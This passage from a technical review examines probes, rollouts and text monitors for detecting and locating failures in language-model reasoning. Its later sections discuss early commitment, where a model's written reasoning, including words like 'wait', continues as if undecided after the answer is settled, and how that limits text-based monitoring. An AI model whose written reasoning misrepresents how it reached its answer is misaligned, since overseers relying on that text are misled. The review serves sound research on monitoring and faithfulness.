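One of Kirin's follow-up tests comes closer to these errors. It covered 1,855 logic answers that agreed with every other readable answer to the same question. The early probe separated the 36 wrong answers from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77). Agreement can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones here, so hidden states might help. But some of the probe's signal could reflect question difficulty, and the probe didn't measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept once the baseline also included the finished answers'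 length, confidence and agreement.

### Using another model as the reader

An outside observer can also run a different open-weight model on the same text and probe its hidden states, instead of training a text classifier. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether each model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's.

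In mathematics, a model's own hidden states gave no advantage. On factual questions they gave little or none at first, partly because the models often failed on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's failures by predicting the other's. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none in mathematics.

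This difference makes sense if factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorised, while mathematical errors depend more on how hard the problem is for models of similar size. The experiment used hidden states from before the model began its answer, so hidden states from during the reasoning could still give an advantage.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with models trained to predict correctness directly. Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. The predicting model's capability mattered more than whether it had produced the answer.

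The gain also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes on factual questions with the strongest of four baselines, built from features such as the question's words, topic and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own question set, the probe for Qwen3 1.7B gained at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the variation between test folds. On two standard trivia datasets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B gained 21 to 25 points, which was 5.7 and 2.2 times as much as Qwen's probe gained on the same datasets.

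Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because switching to the 4B version of Qwen3 changed the gain by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and found no mention of similar training in the published descriptions of Qwen3. That training could have made Llama's knowledge of its own limits easier to extract. But none of the four baselines was a fine-tuned language model, so a stronger baseline might reduce Llama's large gain too.

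### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ in almost every choice that affects the gain.

| | David | Zhao and colleagues | Kirin, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest output-only baseline | Entropy and length | Energy score | Log probabilities with question features; fine-tuned text readers |
| Control for difficulty | Separate results for easy and hard problems | Separate results by length of expression, for arithmetic | Question features in the baseline; pairs of attempts at one question |
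| What the probe used | Last four tokens of an early part of the trace | Average over a finished step | Average over the prompt and first 48 tokens |
| What counts as a failure | Wrong final answer, with a 512-token limit | Wrong step | Wrong first final answer |
| Share of failures | About 41% | 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% | 8% of held-out answers |

The strength of the baseline probably matters most, since changing the baseline alone eliminated the gain on Kirin's first set. Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe's lead was only 0.03 to 0.04 with long reasoning traces and a richer set of text features.

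How much a probe can gain from detecting problem difficulty depends on whether the labels cover whole traces or individual steps. Hard problems make a wrong final answer more likely, so a probe on whole traces can score well by detecting them. Most steps in a hard problem are still correct, so detecting difficulty helps much less in finding the wrong one. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' probes scored so much lower than David's.

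A probe's position in the trace determines what it can detect. A probe on the first few tokens must predict whether the reasoning will fail, mostly from the question. A probe at the end can check work the model has already written, but so can a method that reads only the text.

The share of failures in a dataset determines how many failures there are to learn from, and it affects how well problem difficulty predicts failure. When a dataset mixes problems a model nearly always solves with problems it usually fails, a difficulty score alone separates most successes from failures.

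A probe trained on correctness may instead learn something that usually accompanies it. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether such probes track the model's own judgement of its answer. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions, then said whether each answer was correct. The most informative cases were correct answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, because correctness and the model's judgement differ in them.

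Lu took the average difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers to the same questions in one subject, and used it to rank answers in the other. Although this difference was fitted to correctness, in all eight comparisons it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected. The test covered only answers the model endorsed or rejected fairly firmly, so it doesn't show how often the model endorses wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

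Asking a model whether it believes its answer requires no access to hidden states, so a probe that mostly recovers the model's opinion would add little to an output-only baseline. It would also miss the errors that are hardest to catch from the output, which are the ones the model confidently endorses.

### A fair comparison

A fair test starts with several sampled attempts at each question and a token limit high enough for nearly all of them to finish. All attempts at a question should stay on the same side of every split, including the splits used to choose layers and settings. To forecast failure, researchers should choose a cutoff without looking at the labels and exclude traces that have stated an answer by that point. To check finished work, they should give both the hidden-state probe and the output-only baseline the whole trace.

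The baseline should use the same text as the probe. It should include the trace's length, summaries of its token probabilities, features of the question, the model's own judgement when an answer is available, and a capable language model fine-tuned on the same labelled traces. If a decision can wait for several attempts to finish, the baseline should also include how much they agree. A separate comparison with a classifier trained on the full logits would show whether earlier layers add anything to the last one.

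The main result should be the difference in performance between the baseline alone and the baseline combined with hidden states, with both tuned equally carefully. Subhnil and colleagues instead removed from the probe's score whatever a regression could predict from trace length, difficulty, problem source and the form of the answer. This control tests whether the probe's score contains anything beyond those features, but it doesn't measure how well a combined detector would perform.

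If the same questions are used to choose the layer and to measure the gain, even hidden states with no signal would show a small gain on average. Kazei points out this bias in a comparison of the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines.

Researchers should report the gain across all questions and within questions, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole questions. They also need many more wrong answers than most studies have had. Kirin's estimate of 0.053, based on 735 answers, 59 of them wrong, had a margin of error of about 0.06. If the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of wrong answers, reducing it to 0.02 would take about 490 wrong answers, or roughly 6,000 held-out answers at the same failure rate.

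## Finding the failing step and the kind of failure

Even a detector that passed such a test would only flag a trace as probably wrong, which is little help in deciding what to do next. If the model would usually solve the problem on another attempt, sampling again is enough. If one bad step spoiled a promising solution, the model could restart just before that step. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts waste compute, and a stronger model or a person has to take over.

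Failing traces also differ in how they fail. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examined the text of traces on problems about whether a set of constraints can be satisfied. When a solution existed, failing traces gradually narrowed to repeated checking. When none existed, they followed the wrong procedure, checking candidate solutions instead of searching for a contradiction.

Restarting partway helps only if the trace has a sound beginning. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in 32.9% of one model's failures, and that equation was the first step in 51.6% of those. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning to keep. Adding a diagnosis to the retry prompt recovered 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry. The model's average accuracy was 27.8%, so stronger models may have more failures worth repairing.

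### Three kinds of wrong trace

The rollout rule that Subhnil and colleagues use to sort wrong traces has a compact form. Let $\hat p_t$ be the success rate after step $t$, with step 0 being the bare problem. The best share at that point or any later one is

$$\hat V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'}.$$

The *failing step* is the first $t$ at which $\hat V^*_t$ is 0.1 or lower. A trace is a *capability gap* if its failing step is step 0, *lost midway* (a "PIT" in the paper) if its failing step is later, and a *near miss* if it has none. The table shows the rule applied to three invented traces, with 16 rollouts at each point.

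| Successes after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| Trace B | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lost midway, at step 4 |
| Trace C | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Near miss |

In trace B, the success rate falls to 1/16 after step 2 but recovers to 6/16 after step 3, so step 2 isn't the failing step. From step 4 onwards, the rate never exceeds 1/16. In trace C, no rollouts from step 3 succeed, but a quarter of those from the last step do.

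A simpler rule would choose the first step with the lowest success rate, which is step 5 in trace B. Which step counts as the failure depends heavily on the rule used. On real traces lost midway, the two rules chose the same step only 15% of the time for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model.

Subhnil and colleagues applied their rule to Qwen3 4B and 8B in reasoning mode. The models attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly always four times each. The researchers split the traces at blank lines and merged short pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. They ran rollouts from the bare problem, the first two steps and then every second step, usually with 8 rollouts and sometimes with 16. With 8 rollouts, one success gives a rate of 0.125, so a point falls below the threshold only if every rollout fails.

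A "capability gap" means only that almost no rollout succeeded. Some problems may look impossible because the rollouts hit the token limit, which was 4,096 for each rollout but about 16,000 for the original traces. The test can also overstate ability, because a rollout that reaches the right answer through a bad argument counts as a success.

### What a correctness probe misses

The study's main probe, the *confidence probe*, is a small transformer that takes hidden states from two layers at each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. The strongest output-only baseline used eleven text features, such as the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer. It scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

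The probe's lead is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by a similar amount, 0.037 for the 4B model and 0.041 for the 8B model.

The next table shows how common each kind of failure was and how often the probe missed it, meaning it gave the wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being correct.

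| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost midway | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The 50% cutoff partly explains the high miss rates. More than 80% of traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe seldom predicts a chance of correctness below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct traces.

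The cutoff can't explain why near misses are easier to catch. Given one 8B trace lost midway and one near miss, the probe rated the lost trace as more likely to be correct 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best success rate reachable from the start. Being lost midway still added 12.5 percentage points to the chance that the probe would miss an 8B failure. For the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set beforehand.

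As a result, the probe is best at catching the failures that another attempt could fix. Near misses made up 9% of the 8B model's failures but about 21% of those the probe caught. This may be because a trace lost midway has settled on its wrong answer, while a near miss still contains signs of uncertainty, but the study didn't test this.

A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained to predict rollout success rates for wrong traces, and it reversed the order. It rated the trace lost midway above the near miss only 36% of the time for the 4B model and 40% for the 8B model. The targets favour this order, because a near miss by definition still has a success rate above 0.1 at the last point checked. But the two probes also differed in which steps they had access to, how they weighted them and how long they trained, so the targets may not be the only cause. The order therefore depends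 on the probe as well as on the hidden states.

### Separating capability gaps from traces lost midway

The confidence probe missed capability gaps and traces lost midway at nearly the same rate, so its misses don't help distinguish the two. Subhnil and colleagues built a separate classifier to do this, using transcoders, the sparse approximations of MLPs that Zhao and colleagues used to build their graphs. For each problem, the classifier takes one finished wrong trace, sums each transcoder feature's activation over the tokens, and records which sums are unusually high. A logistic regression then predicts the problem's label from a compressed version of this record.

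| AUROC | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best output-only baseline | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states from the same layers | 0.580 | 0.646 |

The method's lead over the baseline was 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model, so only the 8B model met the required 0.05. But the two leads are nearly the same and both confidence intervals include 0.05, so the difference is not evidence that the method works only at the larger size. Removing problems with doubtful labels raised the leads to 0.083 and 0.065, respectively.

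Hidden states did worse than the output-only baseline in the same test. The transcoder features may have helped because there were 40 to 64 times as many. A control with the same number of random features would show whether the number alone was enough. The classifier also requires knowing beforehand that the trace is wrong.

### Locating the failing step

Failing steps tend to come late. The median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. This gives a very simple baseline, the *length rule*, which predicts the failing step of a trace with $L$ steps as

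$$\hat t = \mathrm{round}\big(f(L-1)\big).$$

The only parameter, $f$, comes from other problems. With $f = 0.75$, the prediction for a 13-step trace is step 9. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the failing step, so this one is a hit if the failing step is anywhere from step 7 to step 11. Since each step has at least 400 tokens, a hit narrows the search to about 2,000 tokens or more.

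For the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on finished traces to point to the failing step directly. On 2,289 traces from new problems, it averaged 46.3% with one version of its training loss, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs, five with each version of the loss. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one version (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but with the other version the interval for the difference included zero.

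The only probe tested on the 8B model was trained to estimate the success rate at each step. It scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Even on the 4B model, the probe's estimates were on average further off than a constant prediction of zero.

The pointing probe hadn't simply learned the length rule, though. In each run, about a third of the traces were hits for only one of the two methods, split roughly evenly between them. Picking the right method for every trace would score about 64%. That is an upper limit for choosing between them, but it suggests that a detector combining trace length with hidden states could do better than either alone.

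A mistake in extracting the hidden states may have held the probes back. Subhnil and colleagues ran traces of different lengths together and padded the shorter ones, but didn't adjust the token positions for the padding, so they took each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. This may have put the probes at a disadvantage in prediction as well as location, because the text baseline had the whole trace.

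The labels are also noisy. When the success rate is near 0.1, its standard error is 0.099 with 8 rollouts and 0.073 with 16, almost as large as the threshold. A second set of rollouts gave different labels to 84 of the 815 traces that the first set had labelled as lost midway. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector would score against such labels. Subhnil and colleagues consider the noise the more serious problem. They haven't repeated the tests with corrected positions, so the negative result applies only to these probes and this data, all from one model family.

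### Why the text so far may not reveal the failing step

The labels would pose a problem for live monitoring even without noise, because whether a step is the failing step depends on what happens later. After step 2 in trace B, only one rollout in 16 succeeds, but the model happens to recover at step 3, so step 2 isn't the failing step. In another trace with the same first two steps, the model might never recover, and step 2 would then be the failing step. The text and hidden states after step 2 are identical in both traces, so a detector that uses only these can't label both correctly.

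Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. If $s_t$ is the text up to step $t$ and $V^*_t$ is the best success probability at that point or later, some function of $s_t$ can recover $V^*_t$ exactly if and only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(V^*_t \mid s_t) = 0.$$

Every possible continuation of the trace must lead to the same best value, regardless of the training labels or the size of the probe.

The theorem doesn't explain why the pointing probe failed, since that probe had the finished trace. It also doesn't show how large the problem is in practice, because the variance wasn't measured. A live monitor can avoid the problem by estimating the current chance of success, which depends only on the text so far.

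### Searching with rollouts

Rollouts can locate the failing step directly, but checking every step of a 16-step trace with 8 rollouts each takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search. The search tests the middle of the trace first. If no rollout from there succeeds, the error is probably in the first half; otherwise, the search moves to the second half. Finding one step in 16 then takes about four tests, or 32 continuations. In general, for $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per test, the number of continuations falls from order $kM$ to order $k\log M$.

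A binary search can go wrong if the success rate falls and then recovers, as in traces B and C. In trace C, no rollouts from after step 3 would succeed, so the search would move to the first half, although the trace is a near miss. Subhnil and colleagues tried a more cautious search that checks every second step and then narrows down the interval where the trace was lost. It came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of 818 traces and needed rollouts from an average of 6.6 points per trace. With the 4 or 8 rollouts they used per point, that is about 26 or 53 continuations per trace, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

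The search's 80.4% isn't comparable with the probes' 46% because the search used stored results from the same rollouts that had defined the failing steps. Its score therefore measures how well a partial search reproduces a fuller one. With fresh rollouts, noise would probably lower the score. Using 100 rollouts would reduce that noise, cutting the standard error from about 0.1 to about 0.03. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses that many to measure how much individual sentences matter, but its test on an 8B Llama model covered only 20 solutions.

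Rollouts also need a reference answer or another reliable check to decide which continuations succeed. They are therefore suited to studying failures on benchmark problems and labelling data for probes. When the answer is unknown, a monitor could still generate continuations but couldn't score them this way.

### Locating the first invalid step

Many studies look for the first invalid step, which may not be the step that makes the trace fail. If a model writes "4+3=8" but usually corrects this error, the trace can still reach the right answer. A trace can also fail without an invalid step, for example when the model chooses a valid method that is too long to finish.

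Rollouts therefore give imperfect labels for whether a step is valid. *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the error to the model that completes the rollouts, which may make mistakes even after a valid step.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* links the failing step to the kind of failure by sampling new continuations from the last valid segment before the first error. For some problems, new continuations reached the right answer, so the error had come from an unlucky choice. For others, the continuations kept failing, so removing the first invalid step wouldn't have been enough.

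Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, used the path of a model's hidden states to try to find the first invalid step in a solution. They ran the model over existing solutions and averaged the hidden states within each step. They expected correct reasoning to follow a fairly smooth path and the first error to cause a sudden departure from it.

They built two detectors. The "teacher" centres each solution's hidden states on the average of its correct steps, keeps the directions that best separate errors from correct steps, and measures the states' position, speed, acceleration and changes of direction. The "student" is a neural network trained to give similar scores from the raw hidden states. Both flag the first step whose score crosses a threshold. The table shows how often (%) the detectors and some baselines were right on two sets of mathematics solutions.

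| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.7 | 88.4 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 |

The teacher can't serve as a monitor, because computing the centre requires labels showing which steps are correct. Alvarez and Baheri present its score as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but part of that score may come from the labels. If a solution has only one correct step, the average of the correct steps is that step, so its centred vector is zero, unlike those of the wrong steps. The effect is weaker with several correct steps, but even random vectors would separate to some extent. Running the teacher on random vectors would show how much of its score comes from the labels.

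The student, which a monitor could use, did worse than plain token entropy on ProcessBench, although the paper's abstract says both detectors beat the baselines on familiar data. The student did well on PRM800K, but when Alvarez and Baheri left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the student's AUROC for classifying individual steps was between 0.51 and 0.63. On hidden states from a different model, the AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.59, which is less surprising because different models use different coordinates for their hidden states.

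A baseline like the length rule would be especially useful here. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more likely to be labelled wrong regardless of their hidden states. A detector could therefore score well on individual steps by learning their position.

### Choosing a remedy from token probabilities

Hidden states aren't the only possible source for a diagnosis. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, used token probabilities from failed attempts to predict which remedy would work. Besides trying again, they could raise the sampling temperature at one suspicious point, or mix the model's logits $z_S$ with the logits $z_A$ of its "ancestor", the version from before the final training:

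$$z = 0.7\,z_S + 0.3\,z_A.$$

Islah and colleagues applied the mixture at a suspicious token, at a random one or at every token. Mixing can change which token ranks first, whereas changing the temperature can't. If the model's logit for 588 is 1 higher than its logit for 578, but its ancestor's is 4 lower, the mixed difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, so 578 now ranks higher. Trying again without the mixture can still rescue some failures caused by a wrong ranking, because sampling doesn't always choose the top token. At the paper's temperature of 0.6, the original model in this example would pick 578 over 588 about 16% of the time. Islah and colleagues' conclusion that trying again cannot rescue such failures is therefore too strong.

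Three features determine the remedy. If the model favoured its choice unusually strongly compared with its ancestor at a large share of tokens, the rule mixes at every token. If these differences are highly concentrated, it mixes at the suspicious token. If a change in temperature would greatly alter the probabilities at the token with the largest difference, it raises the temperature there. If none of the three features is above average, it mixes at a random token.

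They tested the rule on 1,423 problems in code, mathematics and science that small Qwen3 models had failed at least once. Overall, it was no better than trying again, with success rates of 37.3% and 37.2%. The gain they highlight comes from 528 problems on which another attempt usually failed and some other remedy did at least 5 percentage points better. The rule raised the success rate on these problems from 16.3% to 28.5%, but lowered it by 7.2 points on the rest.

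Since the subset contains only problems on which some alternative beat trying again, almost any alternative should look good there. Choosing a remedy at random gained 10.2 points, so the features account for only about 2 points of the 12.2-point gain. Islah and colleagues also couldn't predict the best remedy for an individual problem better than a simple baseline. The method uses no hidden states, but it needs the ancestor's probabilities and control over the logits, which most commercial interfaces don't offer.

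Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, got more practical results by learning where to restart. In failed Qwen3 4B traces, success rates were high when restarting from early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. They trained a small network to choose a paragraph break at which to cut the trace, rewarding it when the new continuation succeeded. The network reads the hidden states of a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model that processes the same text, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the model being corrected. After the cut, the method adds a user message with the instruction "Resolve this concisely."

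The comparison covered four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks. With 16 attempts per problem and one correction for each attempt that looked wrong, the models solved 71.3% of problems at least once, compared with 53.5% with 32 ordinary attempts. The learned cut also did better than starting over, adding the message at the start, or cutting at a random break. A cutting point learned from one model's failures worked almost as well on the others.

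Part of the gain probably comes from helping models finish within the token limit. One model often ran out of tokens in ordinary attempts, and it improved the most. Doubling the limit reduced the method's lead in average accuracy over the best rival correction method from 16.2 to 4.9 points. Jeon and colleagues compared the learned cut with random cuts but not with cuts at a fixed fraction of the trace's length, so some of its success may also come from its position in the trace.

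## When the written reasoning continues after the answer is settled

Restarting a trace just before a bad step helps only if the written steps determine the answer. Suppose a model favours 588 for 347+231 (the correct sum is 578) before it writes anything, then adds the digits column by column, writes "wait, let me check" and answers 588. The error arose before those steps, so searching them would not reveal its source. In such cases of *early commitment*, the model has an answer while its text still reads as if the question were open. Access to the model's internals should help most here, because a probe might find the answer well before a reader could.

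### Three ways to find an early answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from what came before each cut.

Their probe uses the hidden states up to the cut. For DeepSeek-R1 on four-option questions, a linear probe on a single token's state was right only 31.9% of the time, hardly better than the 28.2% for a probe trained on random labels. They therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token's state when combining them. Averaged over all cutting points, it was right 88.0% of the time.

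In *forced answering*, the researchers cut the reasoning short, write the opening of the answer for the model, and read the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. This method does not require access to hidden states.

A *text monitor* shows how much a reader could tell from the written reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question and the text up to the cut, then names the option the reasoning seems to favour, or answers "N/A" if there is no clear leaning.

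### Easy and hard questions

The main tests ran DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

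Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise along the trace. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.95, the rises are 0.10 and 0.60, a gap of 0.50. A gap near zero means the monitor's accuracy rose about as quickly as the probe's. The table also shows what happened when the probe was used to stop the reasoning early and supply the answer. Those figures come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company that led the study.

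| Model and benchmark | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

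The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also does not capture constant differences, so a monitor that stayed 0.30 below the probe throughout would have a gap of zero.

Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe always outputs a best guess. A monitor allowed to solve the questions could probably predict most of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easy ones immediately, since capable models tend to choose the same, correct option. The experiment therefore shows that the text reveals the answer late, but it doesn't show that only the hidden states contain it.

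Smaller models seem to depend more on their written reasoning. For the models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the best probes averaged 55 to 73% on MMLU-Redux. Some of that shortfall may come from a problem in training the probes, because those for many layers of the 14B and 32B models failed altogether.

### Backtracking and early stopping

If a model writes "wait" when its answer isn't in doubt, the word is misleading. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the turning points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, meaning every step where it backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe assigned one answer at least 90% probability throughout. Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These roughly twofold differences are much weaker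 than the claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading.

The timing is even less dependable. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the window size and the definition of a shift. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) reports a similar result with forced answers, which it used to try to distinguish traces written with a hint in the prompt from honest ones. Reversals in the forced answers barely distinguished the two (AUROC 0.520). Hinted traces differed mainly in committing to an answer earlier.

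One of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows the risk of stopping the reasoning early. The model had to choose the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in option B, which followed Python 2 rules, rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence could have kept the wrong answer.

The savings in the table were measured with a stricter threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1. The apparent gain in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is about one question. On MMLU-Redux, the rule saved two thirds of the tokens and lost about 3% of the original accuracy.

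### How much forced answering finds by itself

Boppana and colleagues forced answers through a commercial interface and used the probabilities of the answer letters when those letters were among the 20 most likely tokens. The method requires a visible reasoning trace and permission to insert text into it, but not access to hidden states.

Forced answering often worked at least as well as the probe. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's traces, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe's prediction did on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better on MMLU-Redux and forced answering did better on GPQA-Diamond. The probe was clearly better only for some of the distilled models, perhaps because they perform poorly when their reasoning is cut off abruptly. For large models, then, the probe's main advantage is that it requires less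 computation, since it reuses states the model has already computed, whereas every forced answer requires a short extra generation.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 4B to give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The model changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed varied widely by task. After the researchers smoothed out brief flips, the answer never changed in 98.8% of traces that chose a software tool and 67.0% of those on multiple-choice questions, but in only 23.5% of those on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

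Researchers also disagree about when an answer counts as settled. Suppose the correct answer is 578, and the forced answers after each of five steps are 588, 578, 588, 578 and 578. Datta and colleagues would say the answer settled at step 4, when it last changed. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses the first correct forced answer, so it would choose step 2 and label every later step unnecessary, including the change back to 588 and the return to 578. It would classify a trace that gave 588 at every step as uncommitted, because the trace never reached the correct answer.

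In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its forced answer. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, compared with 13 to 23% for Gemma 4 26B. They conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. But Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning substantially raised confidence in the correct answer, which excludes most easy questions and most failures.

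They also tested whether the later text matters by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, 27% and 72% of the answers stayed the same. Answers could survive the later changes more easily because those traces still contained the intact earlier reasoning. But changing half the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model was using some of the text it wrote after the boundary.

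### Comparing the text with the logit lens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared text and hidden states step by step, using the logit lens instead of a trained probe. At each step $t$, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability $p_t$ above 0.3, and whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far ($a_t=1$) or not ($a_t=0$). Their measure of agreement is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two checks match:

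$$\mathrm{BCA} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf 1\big[\mathbf 1(p_t>0.3)=a_t\big].$$

Suppose the answer, 578, first appears in the text at step 8 of a ten-step trace, but the logit lens shows it from step 4 onwards. The two checks differ on steps 4 to 7 and match on the other six steps, so their agreement is 0.6.

Across nine models and seven benchmarks, agreement averaged 0.619. In the table, "R1" marks Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. ProsQA tests planning on graphs.

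| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 7B | R1 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | R1 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.738 | 0.634 | 0.526 | 0.579 | 0.633 | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.614 |
| ProntoQA | 0.914 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.771 | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.678 | 0.529 |
| ProsQA | 0.280 | 0.364 | 0.181 | 0.307 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.365 | 0.044 | 0.329 |
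| MMLU-Pro | 0.904 | 0.254 | 0.128 | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.193 | 0.245 | 0.897 | 0.231 |
| Logical deduction | 0.669 | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.871 | 0.775 | 0.704 | 0.486 | 0.827 | 0.538 |
| Object tracking | 0.807 | 0.565 | 0.725 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.508 | 0.896 | 0.783 | 0.890 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.769 |

Some of these differences look like artefacts. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 at 7B, 0.193 at 14B and 0.897 at 32B. The 14B model may write its answers in a form that the lens or the text search handles badly. That seems more likely than such a large difference in how it reasons.

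The checks also disagree just as much when the text states the answer first and the lens misses it, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean early commitment. Li and colleagues report that this is the usual order on MMLU-Pro. The measure also has no fixed chance level. In the ten-step example, a broken lens that never found the answer would match the text on the first seven steps and score 0.7, higher than the working lens's score.

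The biggest problem for diagnosing failures is that both checks test only for the correct answer. If the correct answer is 578 but a model favours 588 from the start and eventually writes 588, neither check ever detects 578. Agreement is then a perfect 1.0, even though the model settled early on the wrong answer.

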